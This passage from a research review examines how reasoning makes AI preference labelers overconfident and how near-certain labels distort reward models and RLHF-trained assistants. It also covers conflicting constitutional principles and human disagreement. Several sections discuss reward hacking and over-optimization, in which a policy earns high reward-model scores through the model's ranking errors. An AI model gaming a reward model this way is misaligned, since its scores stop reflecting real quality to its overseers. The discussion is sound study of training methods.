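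The gains were uneven. The same model went from 77 to 96 percent on comparisons about mathematics and code, and from 60 to 79 percent on difficult chat comparisons. On safety, it improved only from 84 to 88 percent, and the two smaller models barely improved. Giving the largest model a written rubric, with thinking off, raised its safety accuracy to 95 percent. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because safety judgments depend on applying a specific policy. Thinking seems to help most when the judge can work out an answer, which is also when a probability near 0 or 1 is most likely to be justified.

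Jayarao and colleagues also found that thinking made the largest model more consistent, with the same verdict in both orders 91 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent without thinking. This is compatible with the other study's results on severe position bias, because a judge can reverse itself less often and still be more certain each time it does. Jayarao and colleagues recorded only verdicts, so a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 counted as much as one from 0.99 to 0.01, and their results don't show whether the remaining reversals were near-certain.

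In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges an answer either alone or with the chain of thought of the model that produced it. On one set of factual questions, only 23 percent of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 58 percent of the answers without the chains of thought and 88 percent with them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43 to 19 percent. The paper calls accepting a wrong answer overconfidence, but the judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts. The experiment is evidence that a fluent argument can persuade a weak judge, but it doesn't test how a judge's own reasoning affects its probabilities.

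### How much comes from easy pairs?

Some extreme labels are justified because one response is much better, so many labels near 1 do not by themselves show overconfidence.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) provides some evidence on whether reasoning makes judges overconfident. The researchers used an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 L to relabel the original response pairs in three standard datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. They averaged each label over both orders of the responses and plotted the probability of the favored response. For summaries and helpfulness, most labels fell either between 0.50 and 0.55 or between 0.95 and 1. More of the harmlessness labels fell between these ranges.

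They then made the pairs more competitive by matching the winning response from each dataset against a new one written by PaLM 2 L. The labels became more varied, with more at moderate values such as 0.7 to 0.9. For summaries, many fell between 0.50 and 0.55. The labeler had not changed, so part of the certainty on the original pairs must have come from the pairs themselves.

The labeler probably reasoned before choosing on the summary and helpfulness datasets, where the original labels bunched, and probably didn't on the harmlessness dataset, which had more intermediate values. The paper describes reading the probabilities of the two options directly, but its appendix lists the labeling prompts, which come from Lee and colleagues, and those for summaries and helpfulness include a rationale step before the choice. Only the harmlessness prompt has no rationale step. The original labels as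 a whole are therefore probably not a baseline without reasoning.

Reasoning followed by averaging over both orders would produce this bunching. A pair with two matching verdicts gets a label near 1, and a pair with opposite verdicts gets one near 0.5. Lee and colleagues found that PaLM 2 L, using their detailed reasoning prompt, chose the same position in both orders for 18 percent of summary pairs. Opposite verdicts could therefore account for a good part of the cluster at 0.50 to 0.55. The three datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the histograms don't isolate the effect of reasoning, though they are still better evidence for it than against it.

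### Longer reasoning and stated confidence

Wang and colleagues measure token probabilities, but most research on longer reasoning measures stated confidence or, like Nakkiran and colleagues, the share of sampled answers that agree. These three measures can differ for the same labeler. In the medicine example, a chain might say that about 60 percent of people would prefer A and then choose A. The stated probability is then 0.60, but the token probability may be 0.99. The share of chains that choose A is also 0.60, but only because the example assumes it.

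Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models often do well on stated confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage on their LifeEval test. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables.

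LifeEval is useful because the right probability is often far from 0 or 1, however much a model reasons. Even the best possible guesses would fall within the stated range only 57 percent of the time on average. Five reasoning models gave an average confidence of 53.5 percent, and their guesses had an average true probability of 54.2 percent. Six chat models gave an average confidence of 66.5 percent, and their guesses had an average true probability of 52.8 percent. The expected calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Reasoning models can evidently state a moderate probability when explicitly asked for a probability.

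This comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because the two groups contain different models and the prompt told both groups to reason step by step. The chat group includes some small and older models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku 3. But the gap is still large between two models from the same developer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had an error of 0.031, while DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, had an error of 0.124. The difference could come from how developers train reasoning models as much as from the text the models write before answering.

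Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by varying reasoning effort within the same model. They asked the models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, and to give a 95 percent interval for each. Well-calibrated intervals would contain the true value 95 percent of the time, but these contained it only 9 to 44 percent of the time across models and effort levels.

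More reasoning effort made the intervals wider overall, but it didn't significantly improve how often they contained the truth. The comparison is imperfect because some models answered fewer questions at low effort, and the ones they did answer tended to be easier. At the lowest setting, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no valid answer to 89 percent of questions because it ran out of tokens first. Model capability mattered much more than effort. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the truth 43 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

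Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning can make models more overconfident. Hobor and colleagues cite a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets had this effect because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. That result conflicts with the improvement with reasoning that Yoon and colleagues reported.

Differences in question difficulty may explain part of the conflict. Models, like people, tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, probably because their confidence responds too little to difficulty. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found that each time the best achievable probability fell by 10 points, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in the chat models and about 2 in the reasoning models. Nakkiran and colleagues saw a similar pattern when tuned models reasoned about mathematics problems. If reasoning makes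 a hard question easy, it can reduce overconfidence simply by making the answer right more often, but it can't do this on a question that stays hard however long the model thinks.

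## What do near-certain labels do to a reward model and to the assistant trained on it?

For a label $q$, the reward model's loss is lowest at a score gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which grows quickly as $q$ approaches 1. Moving a label from 0.50 to 0.60 raises the best gap by about 0.4, while moving it from 0.90 to 0.99 raises it by 2.4. A label of exactly 1 has no best gap, because a larger gap always lowers the loss.

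| Label for A | Best score gap | Pull from a gap of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.499 |
| 1 | no finite value | 0.50 |

Tiny differences between near-certain labels can therefore change the target greatly. The least certain verdict token in Xu's fact-checking experiment had a probability of 0.99998. Used as a preference label, that probability would set a target gap of 10.8, more than twice the gap for 0.99.

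The last column of the table shows how strongly each label pushes the gap upward at the start of training, when the reward model scores both responses equally. This push is the label minus the predicted probability, $q - \sigma(\Delta)$, so a pair labeled 0.99 initially has about five times the influence of a pair labeled 0.60.

The pull weakens as the prediction approaches the label. At a gap of 2, the reward model gives A a probability of 0.88, so a label of 0.99 pulls with a strength of only 0.11. A label of 0.01 on the same pair would pull the other way with a strength of 0.87. The most influential labels are therefore near-certain ones that contradict what the reward model has learned so far, and these include the labeler's confident mistakes.

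### From the score gap to the assistant's behavior

The reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. An assistant that maximized the objective perfectly would write each response with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

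where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B removes $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right).$$

Training multiplies the odds of A over B by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. If the reward model fits the label exactly, this factor equals the label's odds, $q/(1-q)$, raised to the power $1/\beta$. At β = 0.5, that means squaring them. A label of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, so it multiplies the assistant's odds by 2.25. A label of 0.99 has odds of 99, so it multiplies them by 9,801. If the starting assistant in the medicine example is equally likely to write A and B, A's share of the two becomes 69 percent with the first label and 99.99 percent with the second.

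The result also depends on the starting assistant's habits. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the same result as a sum, in which training adds $\Delta/\beta$ to the starting model's log-odds. If a cautious starting assistant is 100 times as likely to decline (B) as to answer (A), then at β = 0.5 the 0.60 label raises A's share from 1 percent to 2 percent, and the 0.99 label raises it to 99 percent. Yang and colleagues point out that an assistant can keep favoring the response people like less even when training works correctly. The objective balances reward against distance from the starting model, so a small reward gap doesn't justify a large move.

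Soft labels can still have a large effect on the assistant. At β = 0.1, even a label of 0.60 multiplies the odds of A by 58, which raises A's share of the assistant's responses from 50 to 98 percent. That share matches the label only when β is 1 and the starting odds are even.

The formula also applies when the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order. If B is better but the reward model scores A higher by 4.6, the assistant at β = 0.5 shifts toward A by the same factor of 9,801. *GARDO* (2025), which derives the formula for image generators, traces reward hacking (earning a high score through the reward model's errors) to these wrong rankings.

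### When the penalty loses its hold

With labels of exactly 0 or 1, the KL penalty can stop working. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, using two responses, one of which everyone prefers. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a probability of 1 only if the score gap is infinite. An infinite gap divided by β, the strength of the penalty, is still infinite, so the optimal assistant never writes the less preferred response, however large β is. The closer preferences are to certain, the less a penalty of a given strength restrains the assistant.

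With a label of 0.99, the reward gap is finite and the penalty still has some effect. A 0.60 label at β = 0.5 changes the odds by a factor of 2.25. To keep the change that small with a 0.99 label, a developer would have to raise β to about 5.7.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that small samples can make preferences look deterministic when they aren't. If 80 percent of people prefer A and a developer asks three of them, there is about a 50 percent chance that all three choose A, and the data then show a preference of 1. With one vote per pair, the observed preference is always 0 or 1. Taking one reasoned verdict per pair from an AI labeler has almost the same effect, because the labeler's probabilities are near 0 or 1.

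They demonstrated the problem with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the score. In a toy problem with three possible responses, the researchers compared each pair once, and the results formed a consistent ranking. They varied the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and DPO learned to always choose the top response at every strength they tried. With an alternative loss that has a bounded target, the assistant stayed close to the starting model when the penalty was strong.

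Constitutional AI and most of the labeling methods described so far do train a reward model, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think gives some protection. They say that in practice the reward model underfits labels of 0 and 1, so the gaps between its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. This is their observation about common practice, and they did not test it in an experiment.

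Underfitting is likely, probably because the pull weakens as the gap grows. Suppose each training step changes the gap in proportion to the pull. With a label of 1, the pull is roughly $e^{-\Delta}$ once the gap is large, so reaching a gap of 4.6 takes about 12 times as many steps as reaching a gap of 2. A developer who trains for only one or two passes through the data may stop well before the reward model reaches the gap implied by the label. A real assistant may therefore move much less than the factor of 9,801 implied by the label.

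### Equal and unequal distortion

Gaps that are too large by the same factor everywhere also do no harm, because the odds depend only on $\Delta/\beta$. If overconfident labels triple every gap, tripling β gives exactly the same assistant. Developers often choose β by testing several values. The experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, included a search for the best penalty strength at each model size.

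Some training methods remove the scale automatically. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and measures how far each score is from the group's average. As *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) explains, the standard version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the group is one copy of A and one of B, the results are +1 and −1 whether the gap was 0.41 or 4.60. This cancels the labeler's overconfidence, but it would equally cancel the mildness of a well-calibrated 0.60. The paper leaves out the division because it biases training toward prompts whose scores barely differ. (Subtracting the average score, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as usual in earlier work, leaves every gap as it was.)

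Conflicting labels on similar pairs can cancel, and the reward gaps also depend on how the model represents the responses. A label's effect on the parameters is the difference between the label and the model's predicted probability, multiplied by a term that depends on how differently the model represents the two responses internally. Two labels of 0.99 can therefore produce updates of very different sizes. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) treats this as a bias in the Bradley–Terry loss and proposes a normalization to correct it.

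Changing β can't repair distortion that differs from pair to pair. Suppose the training data also contain a pair in which one response recommends a dangerous dose and the other a safe one, and that 0.99 is the right label for the safe response. With well-calibrated labels, the reward gaps are 4.60 for the dose pair and 0.41 for the medicine pair. If nearly all the labeler's reasoning chains reach the same answer for each pair and it returns 0.99 for both, both gaps become 4.60. A developer can then raise β to 5.7 to offset the medicine pair's inflated gap, but this also cuts the factor for the safe dose from 9,801 to 2.25.

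Unequal distortion can change which response scores higher. Suppose the reward model's score is roughly a sum, with a bonus for careful detail and a deduction for a dangerous dose. With well-calibrated labels, detail adds 0.41 and a dangerous dose subtracts 4.60, so a detailed answer with a dangerous dose scores 4.19 lower than a plain, safe one. If near-certain labels make both worth 4.60, the two answers tie, and any other small advantage can put the dangerous one ahead, which rescaling the scores would not correct.

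### Evidence from over-optimization

Over-optimization begins when raising a reward model's score further makes the responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used the gold model's labels on 100,000 comparisons to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

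As optimization continued, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the optimization method and on the reward model's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, beyond which further selection lowers the gold score.

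Every label in this experiment was hard, even where the gold scores of two responses nearly tied, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this made the labels miscalibrated. The decline in gold score must have come from responses that the smaller models ranked too high, rather than from the overall size of the gaps between those models' scores. The gold score also fell under best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores and would select the same responses if every gap doubled. Hard labels may have contributed to the ranking errors, but the paper doesn't report a comparison with soft labels to test this. The researchers did try drawing labels at random according to the gold scores, and got noisier results.

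"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better than without it. The paper warns that this result could depend heavily on its settings. If it holds more generally, raising β can limit the damage from a distorted reward model but can't improve the direction the assistant moves in.

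Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In one condition, the response with the higher gold score always won. In the other, they drew each winner once at random using the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6 percent of the labels. These random labels resemble verdicts from single sampled chains of reasoning, because each label is extreme but, across many comparisons, responses win about as often as their probabilities imply.

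In both conditions, the best achievable gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although the fit was slightly looser with random labels. Aouad and colleagues suspect that averaging out the noise takes more data. Their theory implies that the safe distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

These results are evidence against the idea that extreme labels are harmful in themselves. If one response is better, a reward model can learn the ranking more efficiently from a hard label that always picks it than from a random vote. But the gold model assigns every response a single true score, so even the closest pair has a correct winner. When people disagree about which response is better, there may not be one.

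Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace over-optimization in Bradley–Terry reward models mainly to too much spread in the lengths of the internal vectors from which the final layer computes scores. They propose a penalty that restrains extreme scores. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes over-optimization as predicted probabilities converging to 1, and proves that adding a KL term to the loss keeps the optimal gap between two responses' scores finite. The proof concerns the minimum of the loss, so it doesn't establish that the resulting assistant is better.

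*RePO* (2025) tests how larger gaps affect the assistant. In its method, a relative of DPO, a pair stops influencing training once its gap passes a chosen threshold. The researchers tried six thresholds from 0 to 1 on two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Raising the threshold let the gaps grow larger, and the assistants' win rates on two chat benchmarks first rose and then fell. Gaps can evidently be too small or too large, though the threshold also changes how many pairs contribute to training.

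A reward model's accuracy may not show whether the gaps between its scores are the right size. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model scores four candidate responses. It converted the scores into each response's probability of being the best. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but not always.

The best evidence on unequal distortion comes from video generation. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had people mark individual videos as pass or fail for problems such as deformed bodies. An ordinary reward model trained on pairs of one passing and one failing video, with a target probability of 1 that the passing video is better. These pairs don't limit the score gaps between passing videos, so the model could score some far above others because of a superficial feature. A second reward model also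 trained on pairs of two passing videos, with a target of 0.5.

The two reward models were about equally accurate, at 77.6 and 78.3 percent, but the video generator improved more when trained with the one that had learned from ties. Its motion quality score rose from −0.10 before training to 0.17 with the ordinary reward model and 0.33 with the one that had learned from ties. A separate score for how realistic the people looked rose from 0.843 to 0.869 and 0.900, respectively.

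In another experiment, Lian and colleagues added a penalty that trained the reward model to classify each video as pass or fail. The average score gap between good and bad videos shrank from 3.72 to 2.97, accuracy hardly changed, and the generator's motion quality fell from 0.33 to 0.12. They conclude that a good reward model needs large gaps, but shrinking every gap by 20 percent should have made no difference, because their reinforcement learning algorithm divides scores by their spread within each group. The relative sizes of the gaps must have changed, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the penalty pushed the scores toward two values.

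These pairs were videos that had both passed rather than responses that people disagreed about, and the extra pairs also gave the reward model more training data. Even so, the generator did best when the reward model scored videos of clearly different quality far apart and videos of similar quality close together. If a preference labeler returns 0.99 for both kinds of pair, the reward model can't learn that difference from the labels unless the labeler's verdicts on the close pairs vary enough to cancel out.

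## What goes wrong when the comparison is contested?

An AI labeler that has to choose between two responses will choose one even when its instructions support both. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes cases where the principles all favor the same response, cases where they conflict, and cases where none clearly favors either response. The principles settle the comparison only when they agree. Otherwise the annotator, human or AI, has to decide which principle matters more. In the paper's example of a conflict, which is close to the medicine pair, "Take an aspirin" fits a principle of being helpful, while "See a doctor" fits a principle of referring people to experts.

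In Constitutional AI, the labeler sees only one principle per comparison, so the other principles can't affect that label. If the labeler has to choose the least harmful response in the medicine pair, it might reason in its chain of thought that A could mislead a patient whose medical history is unknown, and choose B. The label for A would then be 0.01. If it has to choose the least evasive response, it would reason that B doesn't answer the question and choose A, and the label for A would be 0.99. (Anthropic's 16 principles don't include this second criterion, but it resembles the company's instructions to its human raters.)

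Each label may be a good answer to the question the labeler received. Problems arise when the reward model is trained on the label without the principle in that question, as if the label applied to the pair in general.

The conflict can also lie within a single principle. Under one of the 16, the labeler must choose the response that is as harmless, helpful, polite, respectful and thoughtful as possible, and in the medicine pair the first two qualities conflict. The reasoning in a chain might only narrowly favor giving the information, and the label for A will still be 0.99. The invented 60/40 split could arise this way, if 60 chains gave more weight to information and 40 to caution. Training uses only the final probabilities, not the arguments in the chains.

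### Can random principles restore the disagreement?

Bai and colleagues found that drawing a principle at random for each comparison made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout. They give no figures and don't explain the improvement. It may come from different principles producing opposing labels on similar pairs, which would put some of the disagreement back into the data.

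Suppose 10 of the 16 principles favor A in pairs like the medicine pair, six favor B, and every label is 0.99 or 0.01. The expected label is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.99 + 6 \times 0.01}{16} = 0.62.$$

If the reward model treats these pairs alike, it learns a score gap of 0.50, a mild preference. This can work even with greedy decoding, because each principle produces a different prompt.

This helps only if the principles disagree. If 15 of the 16 favor A, the expected label is 0.93 and the gap is 2.57. It also helps little if the labeler's verdict depends mostly on the two responses, because changing the principle will then have little effect. And a reward model that memorizes individual pairs will still learn a large gap for each.

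Even when choosing principles at random makes the labels less extreme, the proportions come from the developer's list and not from people's opinions. Of Anthropic's 16 principles, 11 are instructions to choose the more harmless or less harmful response in some form, and only three mention helpfulness. If the labeler chose A under only those three, the expected label would be 0.19, even if most people preferred A. Adding another copy of one principle would also change the label.

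### Counting wins without their strength

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of this problem. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. A randomly drawn principle fits this definition.

They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. Here, a response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response, which doesn't reflect how much each win matters. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The information is very valuable to the minority who need the grant,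 but the chatbot learns to mention it less.

Near-certain labels can do the same to principles. Suppose a direct labeler gives A 0.55 under each of ten principles that slightly favor A, and 0.05 under each of six that strongly favor B. The direct labels average 0.36, so B wins. If the labeler reasons first and turns each verdict into 0.99 or 0.01, the average becomes 0.62 and A wins. Reasoning has then changed which response the reward model prefers without changing the verdict under any principle. This assumes that the direct probabilities reflect how strongly each principle favors a response, which may not hold for a real labeler.

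Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when one dataset mixes two criteria. They used Anthropic's human preference data, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and another on both. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with a safe response and a harmful one.

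| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was nearly as good at judging helpfulness as the helpfulness model, but it scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. This unintended compromise came from combining the two sets of labels without marking which criterion applied to each label.

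The researchers also trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. If hidden context matters a lot, the distributions should be wide. In one version, differences between responses accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data and 77 percent with the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent with both. The conflict was therefore detectable in the combined data, even though the labels recorded only which response was chosen, not the criterion used.

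In another version, the researchers used this information to rank responses by a pessimistic score, taken from near the bottom of each distribution. The share of jailbreak prompts on which the model preferred the harmful response fell from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent. Extreme labels can evidently preserve a conflict, as long as both sides appear in the data.

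### Reward models trained on people who disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement between human annotators in two datasets of real requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

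Carelessness did not cause most of this disagreement. When the researchers read samples of diverging pairs, they found that annotators often wanted different lengths or formats, or understood a vague request differently. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14 percent of the MultiPref sample and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample.

They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two ways. One learned from the majority's choice for each pair, and the other from every annotator's vote separately. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it favored in MultiPref test pairs.

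| Test pairs | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses | 0.820 | 0.690 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |

The model trained on majority choices was as decisive about contested pairs as about agreed ones. This is not very surprising, because a majority choice doesn't show the size of the majority. The results for the model trained on every vote are more worrying, because that training is much like using a soft label equal to the vote share, which a perfectly calibrated labeler would supply. It made the model less confident about every kind of pair but didn't help it tell contested pairs from agreed ones. A developer could have achieved nearly the same effect by raising β. On HelpSteer2 the model did separate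 the two kinds slightly, averaging 0.718 for agreed pairs and 0.678 for diverging ones.

Well-calibrated labels may therefore not be enough. A reward model also has to recognize from the text that people will disagree about a new pair, and a model of this size may not learn to do that from 10,000 examples. The type of reward model matters too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score. On MultiPref, it ranked a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair 61.5 percent of the time. Ordinary reward models, which can only use the score gap, did so less than 50 percent of the time. The new model predicted preferences just as accurately as they did.

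### Do language-model judges notice?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested a language-model judge that could declare a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.1 percent of the pairs where people agreed on one, 73.8 percent of the pairs where they disagreed, and only 42.6 percent of the pairs that most people had called ties. So the judge often declared a tie when two responses were about equally good, but it treated contested pairs like clear ones.

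When people disagreed about whether it was better to comply with a sensitive request or refuse it, the judge favored the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. The researchers' method also identified the 50 most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark. For 21 of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether to comply, and WildBench's own judge preferred the complying response every time. A preference labeler with the same tendency would favor A in nearly all its chains on the medicine pair.

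*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning, which these tests didn't do. The researchers asked models to predict how people would divide rather than to choose a response themselves. They used five datasets on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot responses, and models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They tested ordinary RLHF-trained models with and without a chain of thought, and compared them with DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned long reasoning from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They instructed every model to consider possible disagreement.

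On contested items, a chain of thought brought the ordinary models closer to the real split in 70 percent of 50 matched comparisons. But the R1 models beat their ordinary counterparts on these items in only 18 percent of comparisons, and forcing them to think longer rarely helped. For chatbot preferences, when the prompt included no worked examples, the predicted share was off by an average of 27 percentage points without reasoning, 20 with a chain of thought, and 24 for the R1 models.

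All of these errors are large. The researchers counted an item as contested only if the minority's share was at least a third, so a model that always answered "50 percent" would have been off by at most 17 points. The models weren't told which items were contested, but a preference labeler isn't told that either.

To see why the R1 models did worse, Ni and colleagues read 40 examples on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model took into account how people's backgrounds might affect their answers. If a labeler treats a constitutional principle this way, it will look for one correct application, even where reasonable people would disagree. The sample was small and included no chatbot preferences.

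Ni and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting how people would label an item. They either asked the model what proportion of people would choose a label, or sampled 10 answers from it and counted them. On contested items, the stated proportion was closer to the human split in 98 percent of comparisons. However, the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so a model that answered correctly would give the majority label every time, even if the majority was small. A preference labeler gets a similar request when its prompt asks for the better response, so its sampled verdicts needn't match the human split either.

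These results needn't conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models express their confidence better. Ni and colleagues point out that a model can correctly predict the majority's choice with complete confidence even when 40 percent of people disagree. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated when measured against the majority's choice.

Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Learning Who Disagrees*, that prompted models fail to recover the structure of human disagreement even with a chain of thought. Research on contested judgments is still fairly limited. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) notes that most tests of language-model judges use tasks with a correct answer, and that the few studies of high disagreement mostly cover low-stakes matters such as summaries and creative writing.

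### When both responses are acceptable

Some information never reaches the label because the labeler has only two options. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where a rater has to pick one option, with response sets, where a rater lists every option that seems reasonable. It proves that if raters can find several options reasonable but have no way to report this, their forced choices don't determine their response sets, even if they never make mistakes.

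In the medicine pair, a label of 0.60 could come from two very different populations. In one, 60 percent of people accept only A and 40 percent accept only B, so either response will seem wrong to many people. In the other, everyone finds both responses acceptable, and 60 percent would choose A if they had to pick. A developer would probably want to handle these cases differently but can't tell them apart from the label.

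Forced choice can also lead a developer to pick the wrong labeler, because people and models may choose differently when two options are both acceptable. The published version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Choosing a labeler by its agreement with people's forced choices gave results up to 31 percent worse than choosing it with response sets.

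One remedy is to add a "both are reasonable" option, which models may well use. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models questions about court opinions and dissents, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as a possible answer. Most mismatches with human annotators seemed to occur because models were reluctant to commit, not because they took the opposite side. The judge in *Diverging Preferences* could call a tie and still picked winners in most contested pairs. But a judge may be willing to call a question hard without thinking that the two responses are equally good.

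### One set of principles, several verdicts

When a comparison is contested, the label depends on which model applies the principles as well as on what the principles imply. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete OpenAI Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Each model reasoned about whether a response complied with the spec and then gave a verdict. Over 5,000 responses, pairs of evaluators agreed between 68 and 77 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

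The researchers checked examples and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the principles rather than oversights. In one example, a user asked how a bank assesses loan applications, and the assistant described a simplified model. Claude accepted the response because it was educational and revealed nothing confidential. The evaluator o3 rejected it because it contained financial advice without a disclaimer or a suggestion to consult a professional. Both positions are easy to defend, and the medicine pair raises almost the same question. The researchers had designed the scenarios to make values conflict, so disagreement is probably less common on ordinary requests.

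A more detailed document doesn't remove the problem. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) used a long set of definitions to label real conversations for harmful content. Three frontier models still disagreed in 191 cases. An audit of some of these cases found that most were ambiguous. The models cited different provisions of the same document, and a human adjudicator could settle such cases only by relying on a view from outside the document about how suspicious to be of the user.

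*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) is closer to preference labeling, because its models had to decide which of two responses a principle favored. When two different models agreed that a principle applied, they chose the same response 72.2 percent of the time. Repeated runs of a single model agreed 80.5 percent of the time. A split of about 89 to 11 on every comparison would produce that rate, but the model was probably stable on many comparisons and close to evenly split on some. At least some labelers therefore vary enough between runs for repeated sampling to soften their labels.

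A developer could also combine several labeler models so that their different readings offset one another. This would help only where the models disagree in much the same way people do. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people rated the same answers. Agreement between judges and people was 88 percent as high as agreement among the people for the quality of answers to questions about culture, but only 58 and 66 percent as high for two more subjective qualities. If all the judges share a bias, averaging their ratings will not remove it.

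### What if the developer wants a firm verdict?

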